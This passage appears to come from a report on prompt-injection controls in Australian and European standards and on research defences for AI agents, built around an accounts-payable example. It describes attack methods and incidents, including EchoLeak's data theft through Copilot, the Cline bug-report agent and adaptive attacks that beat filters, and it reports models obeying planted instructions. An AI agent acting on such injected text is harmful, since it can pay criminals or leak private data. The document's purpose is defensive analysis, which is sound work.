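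A fluent injection escapes detection for the same reason. An honest supplier might send the words "Our bank details have changed. Please use the account below for this invoice." The part numbers and reference codes elsewhere on the invoice would probably score higher. Lowering the threshold far enough to catch this message would also block much of the supplier's normal mail.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a later test of the method by Google's researchers, on emails that an assistant had retrieved. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable tokens, and poorly against one that produces readable text. However, the method can require almost no extra computation, because a model computes these probabilities anyway.

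ISM-1924 would not have required even that test, since it covered only what the user types. In the accounts-payable example, the user is a finance clerk who asks the agent to process the morning's invoices. The application would comply with the control by scoring the clerk's ordinary request. It would not have to score the invoice that contains the attacker's instructions.

### What the current manual keeps

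The Directorate has kept ISM-1924 but removed perplexity from it after 15 months. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Software development fundamentals*, from September 2025, requires generative AI applications to evaluate user prompts to detect and mitigate "adversarial inputs or suffixes", but names no method. The control's purpose now also includes preventing unintended behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2025 changes* (2025) mentions the wider purpose but does not mention or explain the removal of perplexity.

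ISM-1923, the control that referred to the OWASP list, lasted three months longer. The Australian Signals Directorate's *December 2025 changes* (2025) withdrew it and introduced eleven specific controls for AI applications, such as limits on how many queries a model accepts and fine-grained permissions for the application. None of the eleven covered instructions hidden in content that an agent retrieves.

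The September 2026 edition of the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* added controls against indirect prompt injection. They are under "Excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more power than its task needs. Their introduction states that sanitising and marking outside text "cannot be relied upon" to eliminate indirect injection. ISM-1924, under the heading "Prompt injection", is unchanged and still covers only user prompts.

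Four controls there are new:

- ISM-2156 limits agents to the tools, functions and permissions they need for their purpose.
- ISM-2157 makes each tool subject to two sets of limits, the user's access rights and the agent's authorisation for the task. The agent gets only what both allow.
- ISM-2158 has developers treat retrieved content as untrusted throughout processing, even after they have sanitised it. They also have to prevent it from overriding system instructions, access controls, tool permissions or human approval requirements.
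- ISM-2159 calls for central logs of every tool call, external request and output, detailed enough for an investigation.

If a finance clerk can see both invoices and the payroll, and the agent's task covers only invoices, ISM-2157 keeps the agent out of the payroll. It would not stop a payment to the wrong account, because the clerk and the agent both have the right to prepare payments. Stopping such a payment depends on ISM-2158 and on ISM-2113, which the Australian Signals Directorate tightened in the same release (*September 2026 changes*, 2026). Previously, ISM-2113 required applications to flag risky actions for human approval, and each organisation defined what was risky. Now applications must require approval before any "sensitive or high-impact" action.

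The same release introduced ISM-2126, which requires staff to confirm a requester's identity through a trusted channel before they change bank details or carry out financial transactions. The accounts-payable agent needs a similar control. But ISM-2126 applies to personnel, so a company that hands the clerk's work to an agent could lose the check and still comply with the control as written.

### From a British code to a European standard

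On 31 January 2025, the British government published a voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. Its thirteen principles describe the results to achieve, and cover an AI system from design to disposal. The government planned from the start to take the code to ETSI, a European standards body, which published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as technical specification TS 104 223 in April 2025.

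ETSI then put the text through the approval procedure for a full European Standard from 8 September to 8 December 2025. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), now numbered EN 304 223, has the same title and essentially the same provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting standards of their own, a duty that does not apply to companies.

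The April specification listed 21 outside documents as "necessary for the application" of the text, including ATLAS's mitigations and a beta version of an OpenAI safety policy. Under a strict reading, a company had to work with all of them. In the later European Standard, they are background reading, and ETSI notes that conformance does not require them.

The ETSI standard mentions indirect prompt injection only once, in the introduction, as an example of how AI risks differ from those of ordinary software. Several provisions still apply to it, because ETSI defines an adversarial attack as an attempt to manipulate a model with "specially crafted inputs", and a malicious invoice fits that definition. In the standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation.

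| Provision | Who has to act | Force | What they have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1.2-2 | Developers and system operators | Shall | Ensure that systems withstand adversarial attacks and unexpected inputs |
| 5.1.2-6 | Developers and system operators | Shall | Grant only the permissions on other systems that the AI system needs, and assess their risk |
| 5.1.3-2 | Developers, then system operators | Shall | Pass on threats that the developer cannot resolve, first to operators and then to users |
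| 5.1.4-1 | Developers and/or system operators | Should | Build in and maintain the means for human oversight |
| 5.2.1-4.1 | Developers, data custodians and system operators | Shall | Check and sanitise data and inputs when designing the model |
| 5.2.5-2 | System operators, with developers' support | Shall | Test the system before deployment |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Developers and system operators | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant skills |
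| 5.4.2-1 | System operators | Shall | Log system and user actions |
| 5.4.2-2 | System operators | Should | Analyse the logs for anomalies and security breaches |

For the accounts-payable agent, the developers are the firms that built the model and the agent. The company that runs the agent is the system operator, and its finance staff are end-users. If the company built the agent itself, it has the duties of both developer and operator.

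Provision 5.1.2-2 matters most and is also the hardest to apply. It states that developers and operators "shall ensure" that systems withstand adversarial attacks. No company with an agent that reads outside email can literally promise this, because nobody has a complete defence against injection. Provision 5.1.3-4 states that a higher level of risk remains in AI systems despite controls, and 5.1.3-1.3 lets operators weigh the cost of a control against their own tolerance for risk. An assessor therefore has to read "withstand" as "withstand well enough", but the standard does not specify a threshold.

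Other provisions come close to the threat but do not cover it. The duty to sanitise inputs applies "when designing the model", and again when developers revise it after user feedback or continuous learning, but a malicious invoice arrives while the deployed agent is running. Under 5.2.5-4.1, developers should check that a model's outputs do not give operators or end-users "unintended influence over the system", but in an indirect injection an outsider has that influence. The standard's examples of attacks for threat modelling are data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, which all concern training data.

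Provision 5.1.3-2 may be the most useful of the group, because it works even though prompt injection has no solution. A model's developer who cannot prevent injection must tell the company that runs the agent, and the company must tell its finance staff. An assessor can ask to read these notices. A clerk who knows that an invoice can contain hidden instructions has a reason to check a changed account number.

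EN 304 223 contains no assessment procedure. ETSI refers to a companion specification, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating and validating AI systems against the provisions. The reference is informative, so a company can claim conformance with EN 304 223 without using TS 104 216. Two assessors who work without it could ask for quite different evidence on the same provision.

### Naming a technique or stating an outcome

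The first version of ISM-1924 and provision 5.1.2-2 of the European standard are drafted in almost opposite ways. An assessor could check the Australian control in an afternoon by finding the code that computes perplexity, sending the application some gibberish and checking the response. But the Directorate set no threshold and did not say how much of the prompt to score at a time. A company could have set the threshold so high that the filter almost never triggered, and an assessor who looked only for the filter would have passed it.

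The wording of 5.1.2-2 will probably last much longer, because it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. ETSI did not need to change it between April and December 2025. But it leaves assessors to decide how to test a system and what result counts as withstanding attack. It would allow one assessor to conclude that a system withstands attack because twenty known injections failed, and another to conclude that it doesn't because specialists hired for a month got one injection through.

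Removing perplexity from ISM-1924 moved the control towards the European style. Companies no longer have to use a method that fluent text defeats. But the control now requires them only to evaluate prompts in some way and sets no detection rate, so a list of banned phrases might satisfy it.

Controls that name a technique can last, though. The same Australian manual has a database control, ISM-1276, under which software uses parameterised queries or stored procedures instead of building queries from text. Like the perplexity control, it names a specific technique, but it is still in the September 2026 edition. A perplexity filter looks for a feature that some attacks have and that attackers can drop, whereas a parameterised query keeps outside text out of the command, however the attacker words it.

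ISM-2158 combines the two styles, and some of its parts are easier to check than others. An assessor could plant an invoice claiming that the finance director has waived approval, and see whether the payment software still waits for a person to approve the payment. If ordinary software enforces the approval, the wording of the invoice makes no difference, and one competent test is strong evidence. The control also requires developers to prevent outside content from overriding the system's instructions. That depends entirely on the model's behaviour, so an invoice with different wording might produce a different result.

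## Attacks on agents and the limits of filters and training, 2024 to 2026

Early guidance relied mainly on two ways to make a model less likely to obey malicious instructions in an invoice. A developer can use a filter to catch hostile text before it reaches the model, or train the model to give outside text less authority than the user's request. Both stop many attacks. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers tested both against attackers who keep trying.

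### The best case for each defence

A detection filter is usually a small language model trained on harmless text and known injections. It reads each email or web page before the agent's main model does, and labels the text safe or unsafe. Its training lets it recognise some injections in fluent English, which a perplexity filter misses. A company can add one to an existing agent without changing the main model. Like a spam filter, it is most useful against attackers who send the same text to thousands of targets.

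The second defence changes the model itself. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), a paper from OpenAI, compares the language models of the time to a computer that runs every program with full administrator rights. Operating systems avoid this by giving programs different levels of privilege. The paper proposes the same for instructions, so that when two conflict, the model follows the one from the more trusted source.

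OpenAI now ranks four sources. Its own system instructions come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and last the output of tools, which includes any email or web page the agent opens. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Let $B_0$ be the set of all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that the instructions of source $i$ allow, counting down from the most trusted. Then

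$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1} \cap C_i & \text{if } B_{i-1} \cap C_i \neq \emptyset, \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The model follows an instruction if it can also follow every higher-ranked instruction in the same response, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose the company allows payments only to the account on file, and a clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice that contains an instruction to use another account. No response can satisfy all three, so the model ignores the instruction in the invoice.

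The rule only settles conflicts between instructions, though. If the company's instructions don't mention bank accounts, paying the new account doesn't conflict with them, and the rule permits it. A company that relies on ranking instructions therefore has to state the agent's limits in advance.

Guo and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. A second model acted as the attacker, trying messages on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revising them, so the attacks became harder as the defence improved. The tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret, so a short program could mark the answers. Some tasks penalised the model for refusing harmless requests, because otherwise it could have scored well by refusing everything.

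Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. When people attacked the model and adapted to its replies, robustness rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Science and mathematics scores barely changed, and the model's win rate in chat comparisons with an older OpenAI model fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. This is a good result for training, but a failure rate of about 12% is still high for an agent that can prepare payments.

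Ranking also depends on the software around the model, which has to label each piece of text with its source. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that a model gives more weight to any text with a privileged label, including a stranger's text that the software has mislabelled. An assessor can check the labelling by reading the code to see which label each source receives.

### AgentDojo

Researchers needed a common test to compare defences, and *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provided one. It simulates four settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The agent receives one of 97 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill from a file. The test places an instruction with a different goal, such as sending money to the attacker, in the content the agent will read. Combining the tasks with the attackers'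 goals produced 629 test cases.

After each run, a short program inspects the simulated mailboxes and accounts to see what the agent did. The researchers chose not to use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They used three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
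- Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

An agent that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero, which is why the other two measures are needed.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the model the researchers studied most closely, carried out the attacker's goal in up to 48% of cases. A detection filter reduced this to about 8%, but it flagged so much harmless content that the agent completed far fewer tasks. Making the agent choose its tools before it read any outside text reduced successful attacks about as much. But in 17% of cases, the tools the user's task required were also enough to carry out the attack, as they are for the accounts-payable agent.

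The attacks in these tests did not change in response to the defence. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that it is very easy to build a defence that stops any one particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new attacks. Developers of defences still often reported results on the original attacks. By mid-2025 those attacks no longer worked on the newest models, so a good score against them no longer showed much about a defence.

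### The same model, with better attacks

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed how much a result depends on the tester's effort. CAISI, the part of NIST that tests AI models, ran AgentDojo on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases.

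Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they then developed new attacks on a random sample of the office tasks and tested them on office tasks they had held back. The success rate rose from about 11% with the existing attacks to 81%, so an assessor who had run only the existing attacks would have greatly underestimated the model's vulnerability. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, which suggests that a real attacker would not need to know much about the company.

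CAISI also repeated attacks, since a model can respond differently to the same text. For five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate was 57% on a single attempt and 80% after 25 attempts. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of 25 would almost always succeed, so the model must have resisted some attacks much more consistently than others. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately, because an average can hide that an agent rarely leaks files but usually runs a malicious program.

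For a company that accepts invoices by email, the figure for repeated attempts is more realistic, because an attacker can easily send another 24 invoices.

### Twelve published defences

Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations then applied adaptive attacks to twelve defences developed by others (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*). For most of these defences, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Ten dealt with prompt injection or filtering more generally, and two with jailbreaks.

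In each of their automated attacks, software repeatedly proposed an injection, tried it against the defended model, scored the result and used the score to write better versions. In some experiments, the researchers also used the scores to train the attacking model through reinforcement learning. In others, a search program kept the most successful injections and had a language model vary them. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked by hand.

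| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell trusted from untrusted content | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injections, for use in agents | 96% |
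| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from a secret test task | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent a second time without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate on AgentDojo's built-in attacks had been 2%. The rate rose to 96% because the attacker was different, as in CAISI's test. The two jailbreak defences also failed, with attack success rates of 98% and 100%.

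Many of the injections that got past the filters read like routine office procedure, such as a note that company policy required an extra step. A filter that caught these would raise the same false alarms as a strict perplexity check. Trained models often failed when outside text was disguised as a system message, a failure that ranking instructions is supposed to prevent.

The researchers evaluated each defence with the test from its original paper, so these percentages do not show which defence is best. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power. Attackers facing a filter also saw its confidence score after each try, which a criminal normally would not. The human competitors did better with less feedback. On a selection of scenarios where the search program succeeded 69% of the time, the competitors together succeeded in every scenario.

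Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, as one part of a wider defence. However, a low success rate for known attacks is not evidence that a filter will stop a new one.

### Newer defences and replications

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on a small open model with seven defences from the table above. Defences that looked strong against AgentDojo's fixed attacks again failed when the attacker could observe the results and revise the attack.

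Some newer work does better. *MINE* (2026) describes a filter that looks for passages with little relevance to the user's question. When its designers attacked it with full knowledge of how it works, they succeeded in 4.8% of cases on shorter documents and 23.2% on longer ones, compared with 61% to more than 97% for two defences that only warn the model. MELON and one other defence also had low attack success in this test, but only because they discarded text that the model needed. With MELON, the model answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly. The results for the *MINE* filter are encouraging, but the task was answering questions about a document rather than taking actions, and no outsider had yet tried to break the filter.

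*RAISED* (2026) describes a new training method and reports a test with an automated adaptive attack. The attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from and could not improve. The researchers did not count this as a sign of robustness, and they write that robustness to such attacks "remains an open question". An assessor should be equally cautious with a supplier's test report, since an attack tool that found nothing may have been working badly.

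Checks outside the model have a better record so far. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested ways to stop users from extracting secrets. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, the strongest after roughly 250 to 280 rounds of attack. An output filter written as ordinary code let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. This is an easy case because code can recognise a known secret exactly, but it has no equally simple way to recognise a payment that the clerk did not intend.

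### Whether better models can make the risk tolerable

David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that the comparison with SQL injection misleads people into expecting a complete fix. The reason given is that the technology has no boundary between instructions and data in a prompt, and filters, training and tags all try to add one.

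David C therefore prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable", and there is a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection. Developers should therefore limit what the system can do after a successful attack, using safeguards that do not depend on a model. They should also log failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several tries. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may be unsuitable for a language model.

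The first half of this argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show how often a model will fail. People also receive requests and information in the same sentences, and criminals trick clerks with false invoices. Companies still employ clerks because most of them make few enough mistakes and someone else checks the large payments. So the practical disagreement is about how low a model's failure rate can go when an attacker is trying to raise it.

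In *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's researchers describe training an attacking model against defending models on a very large scale, then using it to make GPT-5.6 "highly robust" to prompt injection. They expect each generation of attacker to help secure the next generation of models, and hope this process will keep pace with more capable adversaries.

There is some evidence for their view. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Every model failed at least once, but the attacks' success rates were low, ranging from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, attacks that beat the more robust models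 tended to work on weaker ones too, but not the other way round. By autumn 2026, attacks collected in this series of competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind then showed, in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, that a stronger attacker could undo much of that progress. They had 16 AI agents work together on each attack, sharing notes and their best attempts. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust of the seven models they tested, resisted attack in 87% of scenarios for 150 attempts and in 66% for all the attempts allowed, up to 320. The successful attacks on it used Gemini 4 Argon itself as the attacker, while weaker Gemini models had failed to break it at all within 150 attempts.

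This test was harsher than normal use because Google had switched off the separate defences that usually surround Gemini, and because the attacker's goal was a harmless but irrelevant action, which is less obviously suspicious than a fraudulent payment. Even so, the result weakens the case for waiting for better models. Criminals can often use the same models as their targets, so more capable models may help both sides. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that defences should not rely only on strengthening the model.

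Whether an attack success rate is tolerable also depends on what the agent is doing. At a rate of 0.5%, about five of a thousand attacks would succeed. Five misleading summaries might be a nuisance, but five payments to a criminal's account could cost more than the agent saves in a year. The optimists may already be right about tasks like summarizing, but a company whose agent makes payments needs a safeguard that still works after the model has failed.

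### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security privately told Microsoft about EchoLeak, a flaw that let them steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read an employee's email and files. Microsoft finished fixing it in May, and both companies made it public on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft found no sign that criminals had used it.

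The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. If the employee later asked Copilot a question and Copilot retrieved that email along with internal files, the instructions could make Copilot put private information into a web address in its answer. The employee's software then contacted the address automatically, without a click, which sent the information to the attacker.

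Reddy and Gujral (2025) show in *EchoLeak* how several of Copilot's safeguards failed in turn. Microsoft's prompt injection filter missed an email worded as an ordinary business request to a person. Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one link format. A third safeguard limited which sites the software could contact, but an approved Microsoft service passed requests on to other sites.

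A strict limit on outgoing connections, with no approved service that relays requests elsewhere, would most directly have stopped the theft. NIST's catalogue already covers this under information flow enforcement (AC-4) and boundary protection (SC-7), two of the controls that Reddy and Gujral connect to the attack. They also suggest keeping outsiders' emails out of answers about internal matters. Their assessment is theoretical, since they did not reproduce the attack. But Willison (2025) identified the same pattern in a dozen earlier products, which combined access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. A control that removes any one of these three stops this kind of theft, however the attacker words the email.

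### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source AI programming tool with about five million installations. On 21 December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort bug reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the computer that processed the reports. That computer shared temporary storage with the system that built Cline's nightly releases and held the credentials for publishing them. An attacker who took over the agent could therefore reach the credentials through the shared storage, although the agent had no permission to use them.

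In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) describes reporting this flaw on 1 January and getting no useful reply for more than five weeks. He published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour. Cline also tried to cancel the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February somebody used the still-valid credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

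That version installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) puts the exposure at about eight hours and says that nothing malicious reached users, since OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The attacker could have installed malware instead. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads.

Prompt injection has not been established as the cause, although the headline on that report presents it that way. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared storage around the start of February. He considered the bug-report agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm this. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker obtained the credential.

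If the attacker got in through the agent, least privilege would have stopped the attack. Unlike the accounts-payable agent, which needs its dangerous permissions, an agent that sorts bug reports does not need to run arbitrary commands. Keeping release credentials out of storage that other processes can alter would also have stopped it. Whatever the route, the February release would have failed if Cline had checked that the old credential no longer worked. Cline now makes this check. Khan noted that Cline advertised compliance with SOC 2, a common audit standard for security controls, while emails to its security address went unanswered.

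The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the model with the lowest attack success rate of the 13 in the public competition. In Khan's copy of the system, the agent followed the planted instruction in every test. One likely reason is that Cline's software pasted the title of each bug report into its own instructions to the model, so the model received a stranger's words with the same rank as Cline's. Training a model to rank its sources cannot correct for software that labels them wrongly.

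## Designs that limit what a hijacked agent can do, 2023 to 2026

Filters and training are meant to stop a model from obeying instructions in untrusted text. Some researchers assume that such instructions will sometimes succeed, and limit what the model can do afterwards. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this requirement with current language models, and recommend building agents for narrower jobs. Paying suppliers is a fairly narrow job, so the accounts-payable agent is a reasonable candidate for this approach.

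### One model with tools and one without

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed splitting an assistant into two models. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never reads untrusted content, which is left to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

Suppose a clerk asks for a summary of the latest supplier email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as `$VAR1` and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as `$VAR2` and shows it to the clerk. Hidden instructions in the email can corrupt the summary, but the quarantined model cannot send anything.

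The protection fails if the quarantined model's free text reaches the privileged model, because that text could carry the injection. Willison allowed one exception, for answers from a fixed list such as "invoice" or "not an invoice", which the controller can check. The design also assumes the user's request is trustworthy, so it doesn't help if an attacker persuades the user to paste in hostile text. Willison called the proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use.

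It also failed to stop injected instructions from changing the data that a correct plan uses. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model makes a correct plan, but the quarantined model has to find the address, and instructions hidden in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the plan and sends the document to the attacker.

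### CaMeL, step by step

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Google DeepMind, 2025) pointed out this gap and proposed a system called CaMeL to close it. Willison (2025) welcomed CaMeL in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* as the first credible defence that did not simply add more AI.

CaMeL keeps the two models, but the privileged model writes its whole plan in advance as a short program. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and attaches labels to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension of CaMeL, the labels record where a value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy uses the labels on the inputs to allow or deny the call.

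Suppose a clerk asks the accounts-payable agent to pay the latest invoice from Harlow Paper, an invented supplier. The plan could look like this:

```
record  = look_up_supplier("Harlow Paper")
invoice = get_latest_invoice("Harlow Paper")
amount  = quarantined_model("Find the total due", invoice)
prepare_payment(record.name, record.account, amount)
```

1. The privileged model writes these four lines from the clerk's request alone, before either model reads the invoice.
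2. The interpreter looks up the supplier and labels the account number as coming from the company's records.
3. It fetches the invoice and labels it untrusted.
4. The quarantined model reads the invoice and returns a number. The interpreter labels this number untrusted as well, because it came from the invoice.
5. Before preparing the payment, the interpreter applies the company's policy. A sensible policy would require the account number to come from the company's records, but let the amount come from an invoice.

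Suppose the invoice contains hidden instructions to pay a different account and to email out other suppliers' bank details. The plan has no line that sends email, and nothing in the invoice can add one. The account number comes from the company's records, so the invoice can't change it either. If the privileged model had mistakenly written a plan that took the account number from the invoice, the policy would have blocked the payment or asked the clerk to approve it.

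Untrusted content cannot add an action to the plan, a guarantee that security engineers call control-flow integrity. The policies separately restrict which data can go into each action. The interpreter enforces both protections, so they work however the attacker words the invoice.

They do depend on the clerk's request being genuine, the interpreter having no serious bugs, and the labels and policies being right. For example, if suppliers can update their own bank details through a web form, the policy above would let a fraudulent account number through. The DeepMind researchers list the work of writing and maintaining policies as a limitation.

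### Information-flow labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that relies on labels even more heavily. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, such as a list of people who may read it. When the agent derives $z$ from $x$ and $y$, the new label combines the old ones:

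$$\ell_z = \ell_x \sqcup \ell_y.$$

The symbol $\sqcup$ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. Combining trusted and untrusted data gives untrusted data. If Ana, Ben and Carla may read one file and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

FIDES checks these labels against two basic policies. The first lets the agent take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision or its inputs. The second lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. A company can adjust the policies for each tool, for example by letting a web page influence the text of a message but not the choice of recipient.

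FIDES plans one step at a time, whereas CaMeL writes the whole plan first. FIDES hides untrusted results behind variable names, and the main model can open a variable if it needs the contents. Everything the model decides after opening one counts as untrusted, so the policy blocks most consequential actions. It is safer to have a quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the hidden text. Software restricts the answer to yes or no, so malicious text can at most make the answer wrong.

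Costa and colleagues show that this design can enforce a property called explicit secrecy, which means secret data cannot flow directly to a place where an outsider can read it. The property does not cover what outsiders can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent emails a supplier only when the company is short of cash, the email reveals something about the company's bank balance even if the text doesn't mention it.

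*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a related gap in CaMeL's interpreter, which follows only the parts of a program that run and so can miss information that a skipped part reveals. The paper concludes that neither system gives a sound guarantee for agents that write and run arbitrary code. This is probably a bigger problem for programming agents than for an agent that runs four-line payment plans.

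### Six patterns and the Rule of Two

CaMeL is an example of one of the six patterns that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe. All six restrict the agent, and most leave an attacker some influence.

| Pattern | How it restricts the agent | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Try to get a listed action chosen through the user's request |
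| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads outside content | Change the inputs to those calls, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | The model with tools never reads untrusted content | Falsify what the quarantined model extracts |
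| Code then execute | The model writes a program in advance, as in CaMeL | Falsify values that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Use any hostile text that remains |

The map-reduce design suits an agent that finds the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and returns only whether it is an invoice. An attacker could make the model wrongly accept a file, but could get the same result by sending a fake invoice. A hostile file cannot affect how the agent treats the other files.

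These patterns are mainly for developers. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is easier to apply to an existing agent. It recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three should work only under supervision, meaning human approval or another reliable check. The rule is partly based on Willison's earlier warning about data theft, but it also counts changes to records, so it covers fraudulent payments.

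The accounts-payable agent has all three properties. The company can't easily remove the first, because even emails from familiar suppliers are untrusted. It could remove the third by having the agent draft payments and emails for a clerk to release. An assessor can check this by listing the agent's tools and data sources. But the rule guarantees less than CaMeL or FIDES. It is meant to prevent the most serious consequences, and Meta warns that an agent that follows it can still give false answers and that a user may approve a bad action without thinking.

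### What the protection costs in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues measured this drawback in AgentDojo's four simulated settings, using GPT-4o and no attacks. The middle column gives results for an agent that has labels and policies but does not hide untrusted text from its main model.

| Setting | Undefended agent | Labels and policies only | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
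| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

In the security test, 152 attacks succeeded against the undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on, after the researchers corrected the benchmark's scoring errors. But FIDES also prevented the agent from completing nearly half the banking tasks. Many of these ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent. Some other failures came from the model using variables poorly, and a better model reduced them. With OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

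Newer models also seem to lose less performance with CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in systems where several agents share a job. Adding CaMeL to each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The researchers first had to document the exact format of every tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before it receives any results.

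Other tests found a larger drop in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 AgentDojo attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. The designers of that system also adapted CaMeL for the test, so the comparison may not show CaMeL at its best.

In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that AgentDojo makes these designs look more useful than they are. By their count, only 6 of its 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after seeing a result. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, with helpful instructions in the outside content, such as a note on a checkout page asking the customer to log in. Agents using CaMeL or other defences that depend on an initial plan completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent.

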